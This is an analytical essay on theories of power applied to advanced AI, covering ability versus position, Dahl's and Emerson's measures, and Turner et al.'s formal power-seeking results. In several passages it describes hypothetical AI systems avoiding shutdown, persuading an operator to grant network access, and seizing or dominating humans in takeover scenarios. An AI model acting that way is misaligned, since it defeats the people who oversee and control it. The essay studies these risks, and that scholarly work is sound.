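# Relational and structural theories of power applied to advanced AI

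## What it means to call an AI system powerful

Power is one of the basic concepts of political science and sociology, but scholars have never agreed on what it is. Some treat it as something an actor has, the way a person has strength. Others hold that it exists only between actors, or that it belongs to a position in a larger structure and passes to whoever occupies that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes the disagreement as deep and seemingly intractable. The disagreement now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because people who call an AI system powerful may mean either what the system can do or what others have let it control.

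Suppose one system proves theorems, designs drugs and writes better software than any human team, but runs on a single machine in a locked room with no network connection. One operator types in problems and reads the answers. A second system checks payment orders and moves money between a country's banks. It cannot hold a conversation or plan anything, and competent programmers could have written it twenty years ago. But wages, pensions and supermarket deliveries all depend on it, and the country has no backup.

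Suppose one AI system could accomplish a wider range of difficult things than another, but more would change for other people if the second system behaved differently. Two people could agree on every fact about both systems and still disagree about which is more powerful, because one uses "power" to mean the range of what a system could accomplish and the other uses it to mean how much difference the system's behavior makes to other people.

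### Ability, position and embeddedness

Ability, which engineers usually call capability, is what an AI system can do because of its own make-up, wherever it is. A good swimmer still has the ability to swim while sitting in an office. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar philosophical definition, under which a machine-learning system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The locked-room system therefore keeps its ability to design drugs even if the operator only ever gives it crosswords.

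Position is what a system has because of its surroundings: access, permissions, resources, connections, and people who rely on it. A caretaker who holds the only key to a school controls whether anyone can get in. If the head teacher has a second key cut, the caretaker loses that control without becoming any less skilled.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report on how humans might lose control of AI, draw nearly the same line. On one side they put "intrinsic" factors, a system's capabilities and propensities. On the other they put "extrinsic" ones:

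- deployment context, which is the intended use together with the environment in which the system runs;
- affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its surroundings offer;
- permissions, the authorisations it has to exercise its capabilities through those affordances.

The fit is not exact. A propensity, or tendency to behave in a certain way, is internal to the system but is not an ability. The extrinsic list also has no separate entry for people's reliance on a system, which accounts for most of the payments program's power.

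Embeddedness is the degree to which people, firms and other systems route their work and decisions through a system. In many families, one parent becomes embedded in a similar way by keeping the calendar, the passwords and the tax papers. Nobody appointed that parent, but after ten years the family arranges very little without them. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes an AI assistant that becomes central to a user's planning because it remembers their commitments and preferences across many parts of life. Embeddedness is the part of a system's position that comes from other people's habits, so it can grow for years even if the software does not change.

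### Power-to and power-over

Ability and position are sources of power. The usual distinction between power-to and power-over concerns what power can be used to do. Power-to is the capacity to bring about outcomes, such as cooking a dinner. Power-over is the capacity to get another party to do what it would not otherwise do, a wording that goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl. For example, a manager who can make staff come in on a Saturday has power over them.

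Both power-to and power-over can come from either ability or position. A persuasive speaker has power over an audience through ability. The caretaker has both kinds of power through position, because holding the key allows the caretaker to open the door and to keep everyone else waiting.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, applies both notions to AI and shows why it is risky to conflate them. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, but so can the patients who recover, so one person's gain in power-to need not reduce anyone else's. Power-over requires someone who is subject to it, though that person is not always worse off. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. He calls illegitimate power-over domination,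 and counts only this kind of power-over as disempowerment.

Theorists still dispute which notion is basic. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) describes one camp that reduces all social power to power over others and a rival camp that starts from the power to effect outcomes. *Conversation analysis and power* attributes a third view to the theorist Pansardi, that the two are aspects of a single concept because both involve changing someone else's incentives. If all social power is power over others, then the locked-room system's theorem-proving gives it no social power until somebody outside the room acts differently because of a proof.

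### Hobbes and Weber

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes addressed an early form of the question in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 10, he defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good, and divided it into two kinds. Natural power is eminence in the faculties of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, are those a man gains through his natural powers or luck and then uses to gain more.

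Hobbes's account of power roughly combines ability and position, but it puts striking weight on position. He argued that a reputation for power is itself power, since people who need protection gather around whoever seems able to give it. He called the sciences "small power" because only someone who has largely mastered a science can recognise it in another person. He also held that a man's worth is his price, which is "dependent on the need and judgment of another". An able general is worth a great deal in wartime and little in peace, even though his skills are the same. By that standard, an AI system kept in a locked room would rank low, because few people can judge its talents and nobody has to use them.

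Hobbes may have changed his mind about what makes a person powerful. Field (2014) argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that his political works of the early 1640s equated a person's power with natural faculties and treated riches or friends as mere signs of them. In *Leviathan*, a person's power is judged by its effects, which depend mostly on whether others help or stand aside. Field's best example is the sovereign whom subjects set up by agreement. This ruler has no great bodily strength, but soldiers, judges and executioners carry out the ruler's orders because each expects all the others to do so. These shared expectations are as real a power as a conqueror's army. Most of the commentators Field surveys see no such shift in Hobbes, and Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, still presents him as the source of the older view that power is a kind of possession.

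Anter draws a contrast with the German sociologist Max Weber, whose definition of power became the most widely used in the world. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can get his own way even when others resist, whatever that probability rests on. Because power is a probability (Weber's German word was *Chance*), it comes in degrees, and Anter points out that one could in principle measure it on a scale. The definition doesn't require consent, since it covers getting one's way against resistance. The subject may hate the ruler, or even rebel, and the relationship lasts as long as the ruler would probably still prevail.

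The last clause deliberately leaves the basis of power open. Weber remarked that any quality of a person and any combination of circumstances might put someone in a position to impose their will, so ability and position both qualify. One of his examples rests purely on position. A big bank may be able to force smaller banks into a cartel because they have nowhere else to go. Weber counted this as power but not as authority, since the big bank gives no orders that the others feel bound to obey. The country in the payments example also has nowhere else to go, but the program, unlike the bank, has no will to carry out. On a strict reading of Weber, any power here therefore belongs to some person or organisation that has a will.

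### Having power and using it

A landlord can evict any tenant with a month's notice but has never done so. The tenants say nothing about the broken boiler. Someone who watched the building for a year would see no threats or conflict, and might well conclude that everyone was content.

The landlord has power without using it, though theorists disagree about whether this is possible. Morriss and the later Lukes treat power as a potential, which in Lukes's words, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "may never be actualized". Michel Foucault held that power exists only when someone puts it into action. Anter places Weber nearer to Foucault, as a thinker for whom power arises from action and nobody can simply own it. This fits poorly with Weber's definition, because a person can have a very good chance of getting their way before they try, as the landlord does.

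If power can exist without being used, it is hard to observe, because the evidence consists of things that would happen but have not. For ability, a tester can partly solve this by setting the task and seeing whether the system succeeds. This tests the "if it tried" part of the definition, although a failure may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. Position cannot be tested so easily, because someone would have to stop the payments to find out directly how much the payments program could impose on the country.

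Some power may also work without anyone using it. Abizadeh (2025) defends a structural form of power that does not operate through its holder's intentional actions. Firms that schedule payday around the payments program's cut-off time are adjusting to the program, even though it has taken no action to make them do so.

Writers on AI risk also describe power that is held but not used. Bales notes that on Philip Pettit's well-known view, the mere ability to control people illegitimately counts as domination, even if no one exercises it. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction, so a society could be in this state before anything has gone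 wrong and even if no system in it has power as a goal.

### What this means for fears of AI takeover

Bales uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in the process. The standard argument starts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's broad definition of power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of aim. Money and computing equipment help with almost any goal, so we might expect AI systems with goals to seek both. It seems to follow that humans would lose out.

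Bales objects that the premise concerns power-to, while the conclusion needs something like power-over, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Power-to can sometimes lead to power-over. Land and easily mined resources are limited, so a system that acquires them may deprive somebody else, and a system with enough power-to might use it to get control of people. But these further claims need their own evidence. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require an extremely strong form of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting it remains speculative.

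The scenario Bales examines involves both the ability and the position of AI systems. They outperform humans in many fields, and they are numerous and already embedded in military and economic systems. What a worried government should look at depends on how much of the danger comes from the systems' ability and how much from their position.

What to monitor depends on whether an AI system's power lies in its abilities or its position. The first view calls for monitoring what models can do, and Stix and colleagues report that some leading AI companies have committed to testing for capabilities that would help a system undermine human control. The second calls for monitoring where organisations install the systems and who could do without them, which financial regulators have started to do. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises financial authorities, published a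 report on monitoring AI adoption that singles out financial firms' reliance on a few critical outside suppliers (FSB 2025). The vulnerabilities it lists are criticality, concentration and substitutability, none of which measures how capable a model is.

Monitoring only capabilities or only position would miss one of the two imagined systems. A capability test would not flag the payments program, and a register of critical suppliers would not list the system in the locked room. Stix and colleagues advise working on the extrinsic factors now because researchers do not yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control. That is a practical reason, not an argument that power lies in position. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and describes power among the actors in a society as relational, a product of how they interact and not of what any of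 them intrinsically possesses.

The main theories of power imply different answers to what makes an AI system powerful. Peter Morriss identifies power with its holder's own ability to bring things about. Dahl locates it in the difference one party makes to what another does. Richard Emerson traces one party's power to the other's dependence, meaning how much the other wants what the first provides and how hard it would be to get elsewhere. Network theorists look to centrality, a family of measures of how important a position in a network is. Susan Strange's structural power is the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others have to act, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) locates it in control over the finance, cloud platforms and standards on which AI depends. Michael Mann explains small groups' victories over large ones by organisational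 outflanking, meaning that the small group is organised and the large one is not. Steven Lukes adds a third dimension of power, in which one party secures another's compliance by shaping the other's beliefs and wants.

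## Power as the system's own ability

Most writers who worry about AI takeover treat power as a property of the AI system itself. They start with what the system could do and expect it to gain money, access and influence as a result. On this view, the payments program described earlier is important to its country without being powerful, just as farmers can depend on rain without it having power over them.

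*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* holds that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. By this definition, rain has no power, and neither does a program that passes or rejects payments by fixed rules, because neither acts voluntarily. The political theorist Brian Barry drew a related distinction between power and luck. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, reports Barry's view that getting what one wants without intervening is no evidence of power. For example, a shopkeeper whose only rival retires gains customers without doing anything to win them. Abizadeh thinks this view leaves out real kinds of power, but many people share Barry's intuition, which supports understanding power as an agent's own ability.

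### Why ability might come first

Ability can lead to a position of power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. He attributed this to fairly small differences in the brain. The comparison needs some care, because a human raised alone in a forest would not rule the gorillas. Much of the human advantage comes from language, inherited tools and large numbers of people working together. Bostrom could answer that gorillas have had just as long to develop these things and have not done so.

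Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes the step from ability to position in its argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives the premise that it will become possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which, at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". These tasks include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Engineering can earn a system's owner money, and persuasion can get the system permissions it lacked. A persuasive enough system in the locked room might talk its operator into connecting the machine to a network. The payments program has no comparable way to turn position into ability, since it will never learn to do something new, such as design a drug, however many banks come to rely on it.

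But the words "in today's world" imply that the power a skill confers depends on circumstances. Skill at military strategy confers little power where there are no armies, and outperforming the best humans stops being an advantage once every rival has an equally good system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and dispute the inference from capability to power.

A second argument for ability is that position is useless to a system that cannot exploit it. A beginner who takes over a grandmaster's winning chess position will probably still lose to a strong opponent. An AI agent with full access to a company's accounts but no grasp of accounting could do a lot of damage by accident, though it could hardly bring about any particular outcome on purpose.

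A system also keeps its abilities when it loses its position. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) discusses someone who can do a handstand but is standing on a shaky boat. Every attempt would fail, but the person still has the ability. Similarly, if a bank changes its AI supplier, the old model loses access to the bank's data and accounts, but it can do the same work for the next customer. In one way an AI model is more portable than a person, because a company can copy it onto new machines. But it still needs machines to run on, so its abilities depend partly on its surroundings.

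These are good reasons to treat ability as a source of power, but weaker reasons to equate the two, and Bostrom and Carlsmith do not define power as ability. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) quotes a 2012 passage in which Bostrom describes instrumental values, which are things worth having for the sake of something else. Whoever has them is more likely to succeed across many goals and situations. Carlsmith's definition, as Bales quotes it, likewise counts as power anything that helps many kinds of agent with many kinds of aim.

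Money, land and computers fit both descriptions, and all of them are part of a system's position. Some abilities fit too, since a better mind helps with most aims. But in the takeover story, ability is mainly how a system gets power, and much of that power is position. Someone could accept every step of Carlsmith's argument and still hold that power consists in a system's position and what it controls.

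### Morriss on powers, their use and their ingredients

Peter Morriss defended the ability view in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). He argued that power is a disposition, meaning a standing fact about what someone or something would do under certain conditions. Fragility is another disposition, since a wine glass is fragile even before anyone drops it.

Morriss named two mistakes that people make when they forget that power is an ability. The exercise fallacy equates a power with the occasions on which someone uses it. A political scientist who measures power by counting how often each group wins votes makes this mistake, because a group that stayed at home might have been able to win every time. The vehicle fallacy equates a power with whatever underlies it. Whisky can intoxicate because it contains alcohol, but its power to intoxicate is distinct from the alcohol that produces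 it.

It is easy to confuse an AI system's power with the exercise of that power or with its vehicle, meaning the resources used to produce it. If a company reports that its model has never deceived a user, it has described what the model has done and left open whether the model could deceive one. If a government ranks models by how many chips their developers used in training, it has measured the vehicle instead of the ability, since two developers can spend the same amount on hardware and produce models of very different skill.

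Carlsmith's definition also seems to commit the vehicle fallacy, since it counts money as power. The political scientist Keith Dowding argues in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) that reducing power to resources is no fallacy if one measures the resources relationally. How much power money gives someone depends on how much money other people have. If a bank error doubled the savings of every bidder at a house auction, no bidder would be more likely to win. Dowding concludes that strategic considerations are essential to the concept of power. His argument supports the idea that money is power, but it somewhat weakens the ability view, because how rich a system is compared with its rivals is not a fact about its own make-up.

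Morriss also left room for circumstances by distinguishing ability from ableness, which is what someone can do in their actual circumstances. Poor people have the ability to eat caviar, since their teeth and stomachs work, but they lack the ableness because they cannot afford it. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, draws a similar contrast between general and specific abilities. The tennis champion Pete Sampras has the general ability to play, but he lacks the specific ability to play right now if he has no racket.

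The system in the locked room might have the ability to run a factory, but it lacks ableness, because no factory takes its instructions. Whether ability or ableness matters more depends on why someone is asking. A company deciding whether to release a model should look at ability, because users will put the model into circumstances the company cannot foresee. A night-shift engineer who wants to know what the model could do before morning needs to assess ableness, which means checking the model's permissions as well as its test scores.

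### Changing the lock

The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that circumstances can determine which powers a thing has. Morriss's distinction may suggest instead that a thing's powers are fixed and that circumstances only determine which of them it can use. A key that can open a certain front door loses that power when the owner changes the lock, though the key itself has not changed. McKitrick called dispositions of this kind extrinsic. Any exact duplicate of an object would share its intrinsic dispositions, given the same laws of nature, so a duplicate of a fragile glass would also be fragile. A duplicate of the key might not share the key's power, because it might be in a town where it opens nothing.

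Many of an AI system's powers, like a key's power to open a lock, depend on things outside the system. Suppose a system can get into a bank's network because it has found a flaw in the bank's software. Once the bank repairs the flaw, the system can no longer get in, although nobody has retrained or otherwise changed it.

In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) agrees with philosophers such as David Lewis that all dispositions are intrinsic, and disputes all six of McKitrick's examples of extrinsic ones. One of Park's arguments appeals to the intuition that an object would have a disposition even in a world that contained nothing else. This is plausible for the glass but less so for the power to open a particular front door, because such a world would contain no door.

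A defender of intrinsic powers can say instead that the key always had the power to open any lock with a certain arrangement of pins, and still does. The change was to the front door, which no longer has a lock of that kind. Likewise, the AI system can still get into any network that contains the flaw it knows about.

This redescription seems right, but it saves the ability view by making powers very general. People who worry about an AI system usually want to know whether it could shut down their electricity grid or sway their election. The answers can change when an engineer repairs the grid or voters grow more suspicious, even if the system stays the same. Even fragility depends partly on an object's surroundings, since, as Dowding notes, a scientific definition would make it relative to temperature. The ability view can keep all of a system's powers inside the system, but then a complete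 list of them won't tell us what the system could do to anyone in particular, because that also depends on the people and things it acts on.

### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of power as an ability to achieve many goals into a formula. They used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent making choices over time. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states. Each action takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness, and each state carries a numerical reward. A goal is just a list of rewards, one for every state. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is:

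POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

- The letter s stands for the state the agent is in now. For a robot, this might cover its location, its battery level and whether the door is open.
- R(s) is the reward for being in that state. Turner and colleagues subtract it because the agent is already there and can do nothing about it.
- The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. A reward one step away counts for γ times its full value, and a reward two steps away for γ² times.
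- V\*(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards that any plan could earn, starting from s.
- E is an average over goals. One draws a list of rewards at random, finds the best plan for it, and repeats this over the whole range of possible goals.
- The fraction (1 − γ)/γ rescales the result. A reward of r at every step from the next one onwards adds up to γr/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the fraction gives back r. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

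Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the first state has only one possible future, in which it moves to a particular outcome at the next step, such as being switched off, and stays there permanently. After rescaling, its score for any given goal is that outcome's reward, which averages 0.5.

In the second state, the agent can move to any of three lasting outcomes. It knows its goal, so it picks the outcome with the highest reward. The highest of n such random draws is on average n/(n + 1), so this state has a POWER of 0.75. The agent does better here only because three outcomes are more likely than one to include something it wants. Each extra outcome adds less than the one before. Two outcomes give about 0.67, and ten give about 0.91.

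An option also counts for less if the agent cannot keep it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in its current state or visit a second one, but it must return immediately after each visit. When γ is close to 1, the current state has a POWER of about 0.58, compared with 0.67 if the agent could stay in either state.

The asterisk in V\* means that the agent always finds the best possible plan. Turner and colleagues therefore fix planning skill at its maximum, and once they have also fixed the environment and the range of goals, every difference in POWER comes from the state the agent is in. They set out to formalise an ability, but POWER is much closer to a measure of position. The match isn't perfect, because a state could include facts about the agent's own equipment, such as a broken arm. But the skill of choosing well, which is a large part of what people mean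 when they call an AI system capable, cannot vary.

Turner and colleagues were aware of the problem. They point out that some choice of lottery ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore replace the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows about. They illustrate this with a small world in which the agent first goes left or right. Going left gives it two lasting outcomes, both easy to find. Going right gives it three, but two are almost impossible to find because each requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number.

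The table shows the agent's power in this world when the rewards are again random draws between 0 and 1 and the agent cares only about the long run. Turner and colleagues give the rule for the "At the start" column, and the other columns follow from the same rule.

| What the agent knows | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
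| The three outcomes that are easy to find | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All five outcomes | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

While the agent stays at the start, its power rises from 0.50 to 0.83 as it learns. An agent that acts at random gains nothing from a better position, as the ability view predicts. Which turning gives the agent more power also depends on what it knows. An agent that knows only the three easy outcomes has more power on the left, while one that knows all five has more on the right.

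But skill is also useless if shutdown is the only outcome left, since the most and least skilled agents then both score 0.5. So in this model, neither ability nor position gives an agent power by itself. Finding out whether more skilful AI systems actually get more out of the same position requires experiments, such as those in which stronger and weaker models bargain with each other.

### Seeking power and having it

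Turner and colleagues' main theorems are about what an agent would choose. The researchers prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best to keep options open. "Most" here means that if one takes any goal and shuffles its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. They also conclude that perfect planners with a long enough view tend to avoid shutdown, since a system that is off has no further options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended such results to many decision-making methods that fall short of perfect planning.

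The best move toward a goal can still be one that leads to less power. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and another leads to a state with 0.67. The second move is better for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals, because the more powerful state is a detour.

Thorstad doubts that the theorems give much reason to expect catastrophe. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states in which an agent can only do things like count sheep. By the logic of the theorems, most goals would then favour going to Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the states are so alike, then counting states is a poor guide to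 an agent's behaviour in the original case too.

Thorstad's objection concerns whether AI systems would seek power, but a system could have a lot of power without seeking any. Someone who inherits a newspaper may have no interest in politics and still be able to end a minister's career. The ability view could therefore be correct even if Thorstad is entirely right.

### From power-to to power over people

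The formula for POWER has no separate term for other people, who appear, if at all, as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER would tend to disempower others. It therefore remains open whether power-to leads to power-over, the step in the takeover argument that Bales questioned. He distinguishes three things that humans might suffer.

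- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to make good lives for themselves, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social connections.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

One of Bales's three categories can occur without the others. In one of his scenarios, AI systems leave humanity most of the Earth's resources and use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation of their own. People could still live well, so they would not be incapacitated, but they would have no say in most of what happened. Thorstad observes that Turner and colleagues' notion of power matches none of the three categories. This is because the categories describe what humans lose, while Turner and colleagues' notion measures what the agent gains. Their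 notion is close to what Bales calls power-to.

Bales gives a reason to doubt that a system's power over people grows steadily with its ability. A weak system could not control humans, and a very strong one might have no reason to, because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from human resistance. Only a system between these extremes, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", would be able to control people and also gain from it. Bales says this zone may not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might already be too strong to need them.

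Even a system inside the zone might prefer trade to force. If it attacked people, they would probably try to shut it down, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, so paying them could be safer and use fewer resources. Bales adds that a system might use economic pressure and manipulation to gain power over people without violence, but the argument for human disempowerment then needs more steps.

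Defenders of the ability view can reply that the Goldilocks zone is about motive. A system above the zone could still control people but would have no reason to, and inferring that it lacked the power would be Morriss's exercise fallacy. Bales avoids this mistake by accepting that sufficiently advanced AI systems would plausibly dominate humans, in the sense of being able to control them, and focusing on when they would actually do it. But his scenario already puts those systems in charge of crucial military and economic functions, so their power to control humans comes from their position as well as their ability.

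The zone may also be wider than it first appears, because a system's abilities can be uneven. Bales notes that a system could be strong in the abilities that help it seize power but weak in others, and so still benefit from human labour. For instance, it might be brilliant at strategy and hacking but unable to repair a power line.

Another reply, which does not depend on the zone, is that an AI system could harm people by using up things they need, without ever giving them an order. If a landowner upstream diverts a river, the village below loses its water even if the landowner has never heard of the village. Bales accepts that an AI system with enough power-to could incapacitate people in this way, whether or not they were useful or threatening to it. The danger is greatest if the system has what he calls broadly-scoped goals, covering long periods and large scales. A system that aims to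 make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more resources, while one that aims only to advise on a single share trade in the next minute needs few. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broadly-scoped goals.

This is the ability view's best answer to Bales, because humans can lose everything in such a case without anyone having power over them in Dahl's sense. Position still matters, though, because the landowner could divert the river only because the land was upstream, and an AI system would likewise need access to the resources it used up.

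The upper edge of the Goldilocks zone, where a system no longer needs anything from people, also depends on the system's position, not just its abilities. For example, two copies of the same model could have the same abilities but run in different data centres. In one, robots under the model's control replace failed parts and maintain the power supply. In the other, the model relies on human technicians for both, so it has to keep them willing to work.

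## Power as one party's dependence on another

However capable an AI system is, it depends on the technicians who keep it running, and this gives them some power over it. Several social scientists base their whole account of power on this kind of dependence. On their view, nobody can tell how powerful an AI system is by examining the system alone.

### Dahl's two probabilities

*The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) defines power-over as A's capacity to get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Dahl introduces the definition by contrasting two examples. In the first, a man on a street corner silently commands all the drivers to keep to the right, and they do. Most people would think him mad if he claimed power over the drivers, because they would have kept right anyway. In the second, a policeman at an intersection orders traffic that usually goes straight on to turn, and the drivers obey.

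The definition compares what B does with what B would have done, and Dahl turned the comparison into a subtraction:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not act. M is the amount of A's power. Dahl's example was a student with a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so M is zero. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98.

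Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an AI adviser. When the adviser offers no opinion, the officers turn down 30% of applications from new restaurants. When it recommends refusal, they turn down 75%. M is then 0.45. Dahl thought that a useful statement about power should also cover three other things, which for the adviser might be:

- its base, the resources it can draw on, such as a good record of spotting bad loans;
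- its means, what it does with that base, which is to put a recommendation on the officer's screen;
- its scope, the responses it can affect, here decisions about restaurant loans.

An AI system's abilities belong to the base. Dahl called the base inert because somebody has to exploit it before it changes anyone else's behaviour. He thought studying bases was indispensable, but that a base shows how powerful someone is only if we can infer from it how other people will respond. An adviser could be very good at judging loans and still have an M of zero because the officers never read its recommendations.

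The officers could often agree with the adviser even if it had no power over them. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl pointed out that a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would come top of such a ranking without influencing anyone. He called this the problem of the chameleon. The same problem arises with an AI adviser that has learned to predict what each officer already wants to do and recommends it. The officers might agree with it 98% of the time, and M could still be zero. The bank could test this by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and comparing the officers' decisions in those cases with their decisions in the rest.

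M does not depend on what A intends. If a father's request to mow the lawn always makes his son go swimming instead, the father has what Dahl called negative power, even though he wanted the lawn mowed. M is therefore easy to apply to software, which may have no intentions. Dahl confined power to relations among people and human groups, so applying M to an AI system goes beyond what he proposed, although the arithmetic is the same.

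M does not measure an actor's overall power. Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought it impossible to say who had more power without first deciding that the two groups and the two responses were comparable. By the same reasoning, there may be no answer to whether the system in the locked room is more powerful overall than the payments program, so a comparison has to specify over whom and in what matter.

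### Emerson on dependence

Dahl's measure captures how much difference A makes to B but doesn't explain why B goes along. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed an explanation that covers lenders and builders, parents and children, and nations bound by treaties. He began by criticising researchers who ranked the people of a town by power, as if each person had a fixed amount of it. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so Emerson concluded that power belongs to the relation and is "not an attribute of the actor". He left personal skills and wealth out of his general theory because a trait that matters in one relation may be worthless in another.

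For Emerson, A's power over B comes from B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with B's investment in goals that A helps B to reach, and falls as it becomes easier for B to reach them without A. The cost of the alternatives counts too, so a job offer in a distant city does less to free an employee from a bad boss than one across the street. Emerson defined A's power as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome, and wrote:

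Pab = Dba

The left side is A's power over B, and the right side is B's dependence on A. B may also have power over A, equal to A's dependence on B. A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A, or Pab − Pba.

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system to read its scans, at a time when no other company sells anything comparable. One can estimate each party's dependence on the other by scoring from 1 to 10 how much it needs what the other provides, scoring on the same scale how easily it could get that elsewhere, and dividing the first score by the second. Emerson left the exact formula to future research, so this is only one that fits his description, and the scores are invented.

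| | Hospital's need | Hospital's alternatives | Hospital's dependence | System's dependence | System's power advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Five years later | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

When the hospital installs the software, its own radiologists can still read most of the scans. Over the next five years several of them retire, the hospital hires no replacements, and the younger doctors never learn to read scans without the software. The system's power advantage rises from 0 to 6, even though the software has not changed and the hospital needs diagnoses no more than before. The table lists the system as a party to the relation. If it listed the company that sells the system instead, the hospital's dependence would grow for the same reasons.

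Ability still matters in this account, because people want help from capable systems. But Emerson suspected that scarcity matters more, and that people value physicists above plumbers because physicists are harder to replace rather than because they contribute more. An excellent diagnostic system would have little power over a hospital that could buy others just as good.

Relations with the same power advantage can also differ in how much power the parties have over each other. If the hospital and the system each had a dependence of 8, the advantage would be zero, as it was at installation, but each could now do the other far more harm. Emerson's example was Leopold and Loeb, two students who committed a murder together in 1924. They may have been as evenly matched as two casual friends, but each had profound power over the other. Later researchers measure the difference in dependence and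 the total separately. Gulati and Sytch (2007) describe work by Casciaro and Piskorski, who called the difference dependence asymmetry and the total joint dependence, and argued that high joint dependence makes it easier for a weaker firm to merge with a stronger partner that resists.

Emerson supported his theory with two of his own experiments. People conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. These results fit his two sources of dependence, though conforming to a group is very different from obeying a supplier. Later experiments tested the idea more directly by having people bargain in small networks.

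### Four ways to restore the balance

Emerson thought that unequal relations tend to be unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party looks for relief. Sometimes the weaker party only changes how it feels, which Emerson called cost reduction. For example, doctors who must write their notes in the only format a diagnostic system accepts may come to think of that format as good style. They would then mind the requirement less but depend on the system just as much.

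Since each party's dependence has two sources, Emerson counted exactly four changes that would reduce the imbalance itself.

**Wanting less.** The weaker party can lose interest in what the stronger one provides. Emerson imagined a child who gradually stops caring about play after their only playmate becomes bossy. An office manager who resents her AI writing assistant's new terms might decide her reports need less polish. This is harder for the hospital, which will always need diagnoses.

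A party can also reduce its dependence by finding alternatives. Builders who can borrow from only one lender, for example, will welcome a second. The hospital could buy another system or keep enough radiologists to cover an outage. If this brought its alternatives back up from 1 to 4, its dependence would fall from 8 to 2. Paying for this would be difficult, because for most of the year the hospital would employ radiologists it hardly seemed to need.

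A weaker party can give the stronger party a reason to stay in the relationship. Emerson observed that groups often do this by granting prestige, which is easy for them to give and which the recipient may value highly. The hospital could let its supplier advertise the hospital as a flagship customer, which would make the supplier more reluctant to lose the hospital's business. A similar approach might work on an AI system with goals of its own, which people could offer more computing time, but a system without goals would have no use for the offer.

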